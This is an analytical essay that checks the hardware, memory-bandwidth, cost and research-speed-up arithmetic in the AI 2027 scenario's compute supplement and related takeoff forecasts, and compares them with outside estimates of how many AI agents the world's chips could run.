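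Newer models compress their caches. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 KB per token, by Erdil's estimate, and Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 come to 35 KB. Dean's model stores 1.25 MB, about 36 times as much as Kimi K2.6. It is also far larger, but Nesov expects the cache per token to grow no faster than the square root of active parameters. If it grew that fast, a model with 2.5 trillion active parameters and Kimi's design would store about 310 KB per token, so 25 GB would hold about 80,000 tokens. Compression could therefore allow contexts four times as long as Dean assumed, but not ten times. The compression method used in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.6 also roughly quadruples the arithmetic of attention. In Erdil's model, that arithmetic can become the main limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

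### Delays between chips

Dean was relatively confident that communication between chips would not change the curves much. Erdil found that with short contexts, communication delays limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. Doubling memory bandwidth alone shortens the time per token by at most 20%.

The delays add up because a model's layers run in sequence. Each layer has four matrix multiplications, also done in sequence, and the chips must combine their results after each one before continuing. Dean's 250-layer model would need 1,000 such exchanges per token. On H100s, each exchange has a base delay of 6.8 microseconds, for a total of 6.8 milliseconds per token. This alone would limit a copy to 147 tokens a second, and memory reads would lower the speed to about 90. At Dean's fast extreme of 1,350 tokens a second, each exchange could take no more than 0.7 microseconds.

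Dean's calculation leaves out speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, so reading the weights and caches once can yield several tokens. Erdil found that this could roughly double the speed, and Epoch AI says the best current versions triple it.

In Epoch AI's fit to real test runs, the chips achieved only 30% of their advertised memory bandwidth, partly because of communication, and lost another 5 milliseconds per step. With a rough correction for these losses, Dean's 300,000 copies would run at 51 tokens a second, or about 150 with speculative decoding. Faster memory could make up the difference. Dean's chip has 360 stacks of HBM4E memory at 2 TB a second each, while Nesov expects 3.6 to 4.0 TB a second from each stack, which would raise the speed to between 230 and 245 tokens a second. Dean's figure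 of 230 is therefore at least within reach, although the close match is partly a coincidence because Epoch AI's losses come from a much smaller model on different hardware.

### Current hardware, speeds and costs

The 2027-IC does not require exotic memory. It has 12 TB a second of bandwidth for each H100-sized piece of silicon, compared with 11 for Nvidia's ordinary Rubin chip by Nesov's figures. It differs from Rubin mainly in having less processing power for the same bandwidth. Because Dean fixes the budget in H100e, this raises the number of copies. If OpenBrain used Nvidia's B200 for the same 400,000 H100e, it would get 44% of the bandwidth, and 300,000 copies would run at about 100 tokens a second.

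The number of agents a chip can run also depends on more than bandwidth. Artificial Analysis's AgentPerf benchmark replays the work of coding agents. In that benchmark, a GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro and an H200 supported 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 has only 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth. Much of the gap probably comes from memory capacity. The model's 1.6 trillion parameters would fill most of the memory of an eight-chip H200 server and leave little for caches, while a GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of memory.

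Some chips, such as the Cerebras WSE-3, avoid the bandwidth limit by keeping data in memory built into the processor. Dean lists the WSE-3's memory bandwidth as 21,000 TB a second, but its capacity as only 44 GB. This design suits a small number of very fast copies, because one copy's cache would fill more than half of that memory. The caches of 300,000 copies would need about 170,000 of these chips, at $2–3 million each.

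Commercial services run much more slowly than OpenBrain's copies. In May 2026, Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 running at 30–35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40–45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50–60, or three to six times human speed. Higher speeds are possible but expensive, because each chip serves fewer users. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists a B200 producing a total of 255 tokens a second on DeepSeek V4 Pro when each user gets 75, which is enough for three or four users per chip. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists a test run in which a single user of the same model on B300 hardware got 216 tokens a second. That is close to Dean's 230, but for one user at a time and on a smaller model.

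Outside estimates support the forecast's number of copies better than their speed. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the AI hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. In the forecast, OpenBrain uses about 1% of the world's compute for research automation in late 2027. One percent of Li and Bye's estimate is between a few hundred thousand and a few million agents, a range that includes Dean's 600,000 copies.

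The implied cost per token looks too low. At Dean's price of $600,000 each, 4,000 chips cost $2.4 billion. If they ran continuously for four years, the hardware would cost about $0.28 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 sells for $30 per million, and Epoch AI guesses that half of that is profit, which would put its cost at about $15. The $0.28 leaves out electricity, buildings and idle time, but these are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold gap. Part of the gap comes from the chip's price. Per unit of bandwidth, the 2027-IC costs less than a fifth as much as the best Nvidia chip in Dean's table, because Dean prices it close to manufacturing cost. With memory as scarce as it is now, OpenBrain would probably pay much more.

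### Mismatches within the supplement

Dean's summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, while the table gives 600,000 at 43 times. The summary's figures require almost twice as many tokens a second in total from the same hardware. With 25 GB caches, a million copies on 10,000 chips could not exceed 288 tokens a second each, however the chips were grouped. Reaching the summary's speed would require caches of 14 GB or less, so the table is the safer source.

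A footnote gives the 2027-IC's memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB, or 8.6 TB, about half of the stated 17.8 TB. The footnote is probably wrong, since Nesov's figures for HBM4E give 48 GB per stack, or 17.3 TB in total. The discrepancy would matter little except at the extreme with the most copies. In the early 2027 reconstruction, for example, each group of four chips uses only 12.5 of its 71 TB for weights and caches.

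The number of bits used to store each weight and cache value matters more. Dean's table labels the model as 8-bit, but the worked example uses 4 bits for both. At 8 bits, the weights and caches would double in size, and 300,000 copies would run at 115 tokens a second instead of 230. For Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI assumes 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. With that combination, Dean's copies would run at 144 tokens a second.

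## What the copies would amount to as labour

AI 2027 counts four copies of Agent-3 as one top human coder working at 30 times normal speed, so OpenBrain's 200,000 copies amount to 50,000 such coders. A footnote to the same passage estimates roughly eight copies per coder, which would make 25,000. The AI Futures Project had not reconciled the two figures by July 2026. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement on how fast AI would improve after automating coding, also uses four copies per coder, but assumes about 400 tokens a second per copy instead of 300.

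An agent may use the extra copies to make several attempts at a problem in parallel and keep the best one, or it may hand parts of the job to smaller models. At 300 tokens a second per copy, the work of one coder at ordinary human speed takes 40 tokens a second with four copies per coder and 80 with eight. The scenario equates human thinking with 10 tokens a second, so it already assumes that AIs need four to eight times as many tokens as a person to do the same work.

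The choice between four and eight copies per coder affects whether Agent-3 meets the scenario's own definition of a superhuman coder. The definition requires that the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each 30 times as fast as its top coder. Four copies per coder gives a workforce of 50,000, enough for a company with about 1,700 researchers, while eight gives 25,000, enough for about 830. The AI Futures Project compared OpenBrain in early 2026 to a technology company of about 3,000 people, so OpenBrain could easily fall short with eight copies per coder. Halving the workforce would slow research by only about a fifth, if the relationship follows Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that 30 times as many researchers working in parallel would triple the rate of progress.

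### Speed in tokens and speed at tasks

In AI 2027's chart, "30x" is a speed measured in tokens, but in the definition of a superhuman coder it means that coding tasks take a thirtieth of the time, however fast the agent thinks. Kokotajlo and Lifland also left out time spent waiting for experiments.

An agent that codes 30 times as fast as a person would finish an eight-hour job in 16 minutes. If compiling and testing took eight of those minutes, the agent would have to think 60 times as fast as a person to finish in the other eight. It could partly make up for this by splitting the job among several copies, but that doesn't help when each step depends on the result of the previous test. Experiments are a bigger obstacle, because a training run that needs a thousand chips for a day still needs them however fast the researcher thinks.

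### Why research speeds up only fourfold

The scenario measures AI's effect on research with an AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 4 means that one week of work with AI improves algorithms as much as four weeks without it. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and growth in compute accounts for the other half. Compute keeps growing at its normal rate, so total progress speeds up by only about half the multiplier.

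| 2027 | Copies | Compute for experiments | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200,000 | 14% | 4x | about 2x |
| June | 250,000 | 25% | 10x | about 5x |
| September | 300,000 | 28% | 50x | about 25x |

The September figure for overall progress is calculated by the same rule as the other two. The 25% for June comes from the scenario, while Dean gives 21% for that quarter.

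In Dean's figures, compute for experiments becomes scarcer relative to labour. In 2024 OpenAI had about 10,000 H100s for experiments, or ten for each of the 1,000 employees in Dean's estimate. In early 2027 OpenBrain has about a million H100e for experiments, but its AI coders do the work of 1.5 million people working at ordinary speed, which leaves about two thirds of an H100e per human equivalent.

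Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster but do little to shorten the time spent running experiments or deciding what to try next. Research would benefit mostly from better use of chips. Because the code for the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished, the company could concentrate its chips on the most important project, for a gain of 1.5x to 3x. Running smaller experiments would add another 1.2x to 2x, as would catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. More elaborate experiments would add 1.1x to 1.5x. Some of this gain would be lost because copies of one model share the same blind spots. Multiplying these effects together gives 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x, and the scenario uses 4x.

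The same method gave 417x for an AI that can do a researcher's whole job, the level reached in August 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and relied on surveys instead. They first imagined every researcher working 30 times as fast with the same chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. They assumed that each hour would then produce 22% of the normal progress, so research would go about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers would triple that, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by 2.5. The loss of diversity would perhaps halve the total. The result was 26x, close to the 24x they derived from another survey, and they settled on 25x. Agent-4 exceeds this in September and is heading towards the 250x forecast for an AI vastly better than any human researcher.

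The 22% is based on very little evidence. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would progress with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies needs more compute, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute. The failure of the 417x estimate also casts doubt on the 5x for coders, which came from the same kind of calculation, as they acknowledged.

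Dean keeps research automation at 6% because more copies would add to labour that is already abundant and take chips from experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures suggest that 6% may be too low by late 2027. If their averages held for small changes too, doubling the number of copies would speed up research by about 25%. Taking the chips for this from experiments would cut the experiments' share of compute from 35% to 29% and slow research by about 7%. The gain from more copies should shrink as their number grows, so the best share for research automation could still be near 6%, but Dean did not calculate it.

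### The dispute over experiment compute

Sceptics of the scenario often cite Amdahl's law from computer engineering, which implies that if one step takes 10% of the time and cannot be sped up, the whole process can never go more than 10 times as fast. In the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one sceptic argued that research is limited by its slowest step in this way, but accepted that choosing experiments very well could partly compensate.

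Kokotajlo and Lifland base their reply on that exception. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Amdahl's law would limit the gain to 2x, but an AI that chose experiments ten times as valuable could still exceed that limit. Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments is called research taste. They asked eight current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company staffed entirely by its best people with one staffed by its median people. The median answer was that the first would progress 6.25 times as fast, with research taste alone worth 3.25x.

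This is a good answer to Amdahl's law, but it doesn't settle how much research depends on compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the Gemini programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. In an informal Twitter poll cited by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the median answer from 185 respondents was between 1.2x and 2x. If the Gemini figure also applied to reductions in compute, researchers with a thirtieth of the compute would progress at 9% of normal speed instead of 22%, and the 26x estimate would fall to about 10x. The Gemini guess covers a whole programme, including its large training runs, so it probably overstates how much algorithmic research depends on compute.

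The dispute is also about whether progress would keep accelerating. Researchers describe this with a number, *r*, which is how many times the value of the AIs' labour doubles when the total research done doubles. If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate was about 4. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of AI takeoff, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett think *r* is already near or below 1, or soon would be, once the need for experiments and data is included, and that the acceleration would therefore end before software became 10 times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that estimates like Davidson's mostly measure how much less compute existing abilities come to need, and give too little weight to new ones. They may be right, but new abilities are also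 much harder to measure.

The authors have since moved some way towards the sceptics. On the AXRP podcast, Lifland estimated that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15-fold if research taste did not improve. Lifland also described an error in the original timelines model, which assumed that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of software progress. The gain is smaller because improvements get harder to find as research advances. The newer model corrects this and lets compute grow, which *Takeoff Forecast* did not. Lifland's median estimate of the time from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with about a one in five chance of more than ten. In the scenario, the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months.

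Lifland expects growth in compute and in the number of researchers to slow sharply in the 2030s. This is one reason Lifland's forecasts have a long tail, and they would otherwise be significantly earlier. If AI has not automated research by the time compute growth slows, the remaining steps could take many more years. The sceptics and the authors therefore agree that compute matters a great deal, but they disagree about how far better research could make up for a shortage of it.

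The AI Futures Project's November 2026 estimate, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, is that AI speeds up research 1.7x. This suggests that limited experiment compute has not prevented AI from accelerating research, but the speed-up is less than half the 4x that the scenario forecasts for March 2027.

Lifland thinks the most important unknown in forecasting a very fast takeoff is how quickly AIs' research taste improves, and said that essentially no one had studied this publicly. The overall speed-up is also getting harder to measure. METR used to compare programmers working with and without AI, but few are now willing to work without it.

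### Later assumptions about copies

The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts depend less on the number of copies. In these, the automated coder only has to match the company's existing coders, not a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast, so a company could reach that milestone with far fewer copies or much slower ones. Compute for running AIs still affects what happens after that. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) discusses two earlier models, Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, which treat compute for automation and compute for experiments as separate inputs to research. Lifland's team took a similar approach to diminishing returns.

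In the same AXRP interview, Lifland described a forthcoming scenario, evidently the one later released as *AI 2040*. It is partly a recommendation, in which the US government acts as the authors hope it will. It assumes that AI better than top experts would otherwise arrive in about 2030. Lifland gave no new figures for copies or chips, though a later date would allow more of both.

### Workers for the rest of the economy

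Dean's supplement counts only the copies that do OpenBrain's own research. In early 2027 the company also uses 20% of its compute, or 1.4 million H100e, to serve customers. As an illustration, if these chips ran Agent-3 as efficiently as the research chips do, they would run about 670,000 copies at 30 times human speed. Counting eight copies as one worker, that is equivalent to 2.5 million people working at ordinary speed, or 5 million if four copies count as one worker. Agent-3-mini, which OpenBrain releases in July, costs a tenth as much to run, so the same chips could supply the equivalent of 25 to 50 million people.

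Agent-3 would add the equivalent of 1.5–3% of the US labour force of about 170 million people, and Agent-3-mini 15–30%. But chips can run all 168 hours of the week, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. Running all week, Agent-3 would do the work of 10 to 21 million full-time workers, and Agent-3-mini the work of 105 to 210 million.

These are upper limits for several reasons. OpenBrain would serve many customers on ordinary Nvidia chips, which run fewer copies per H100e than the in-house chip. Customers' demand varies through the day, and much of it would be for chatbots that wait for a person to reply. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) leaves out such use and counts only agents that work 40 hours a week without waiting for instructions. The ratio of copies to workers comes from coding, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same in law or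 accounting. Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3, though in the scenario it is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) makes a similar estimate for existing hardware. It compares the number of tokens that OpenAI's models could process in a day with the number a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. Epoch AI's explanation of the method gives a figure of 7 million digital workers, while the article's summary gives tens of millions. Both figures apply only to the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do.

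OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half of them served users, 7 million workers would be about eight per H100e, compared with two to four in the calculation for Agent-3. A lower number is plausible for a much larger model, even on better chips. At the Agent-3 ratio, the 100 million H100e that Dean expects worldwide at the end of 2027 would amount to 180 to 360 million workers at ordinary human speed. This overlaps with Li and Bye's estimate of tens to hundreds of millions of agents, although they counted agents running on current models, not workers.

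Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, reached a much lower figure of 8 million AI workers for the world's compute, compared with about 1 billion human knowledge workers. Even if AI could do all knowledge work, it would then have added only about 1% to the workforce. Such estimates go out of date quickly. Milkweed noted that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years, while the number of chips was only doubling each year.

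All these estimates depend on how many tokens a job takes, which *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* describes as poorly measured. The scenario's four or eight copies per coder imply 1.2 to 2.3 million tokens for eight hours of human work. If a job needed ten times as many tokens, because the agent made more attempts or checked its work more thoroughly, the estimate of 5 million workers would fall to 500,000.
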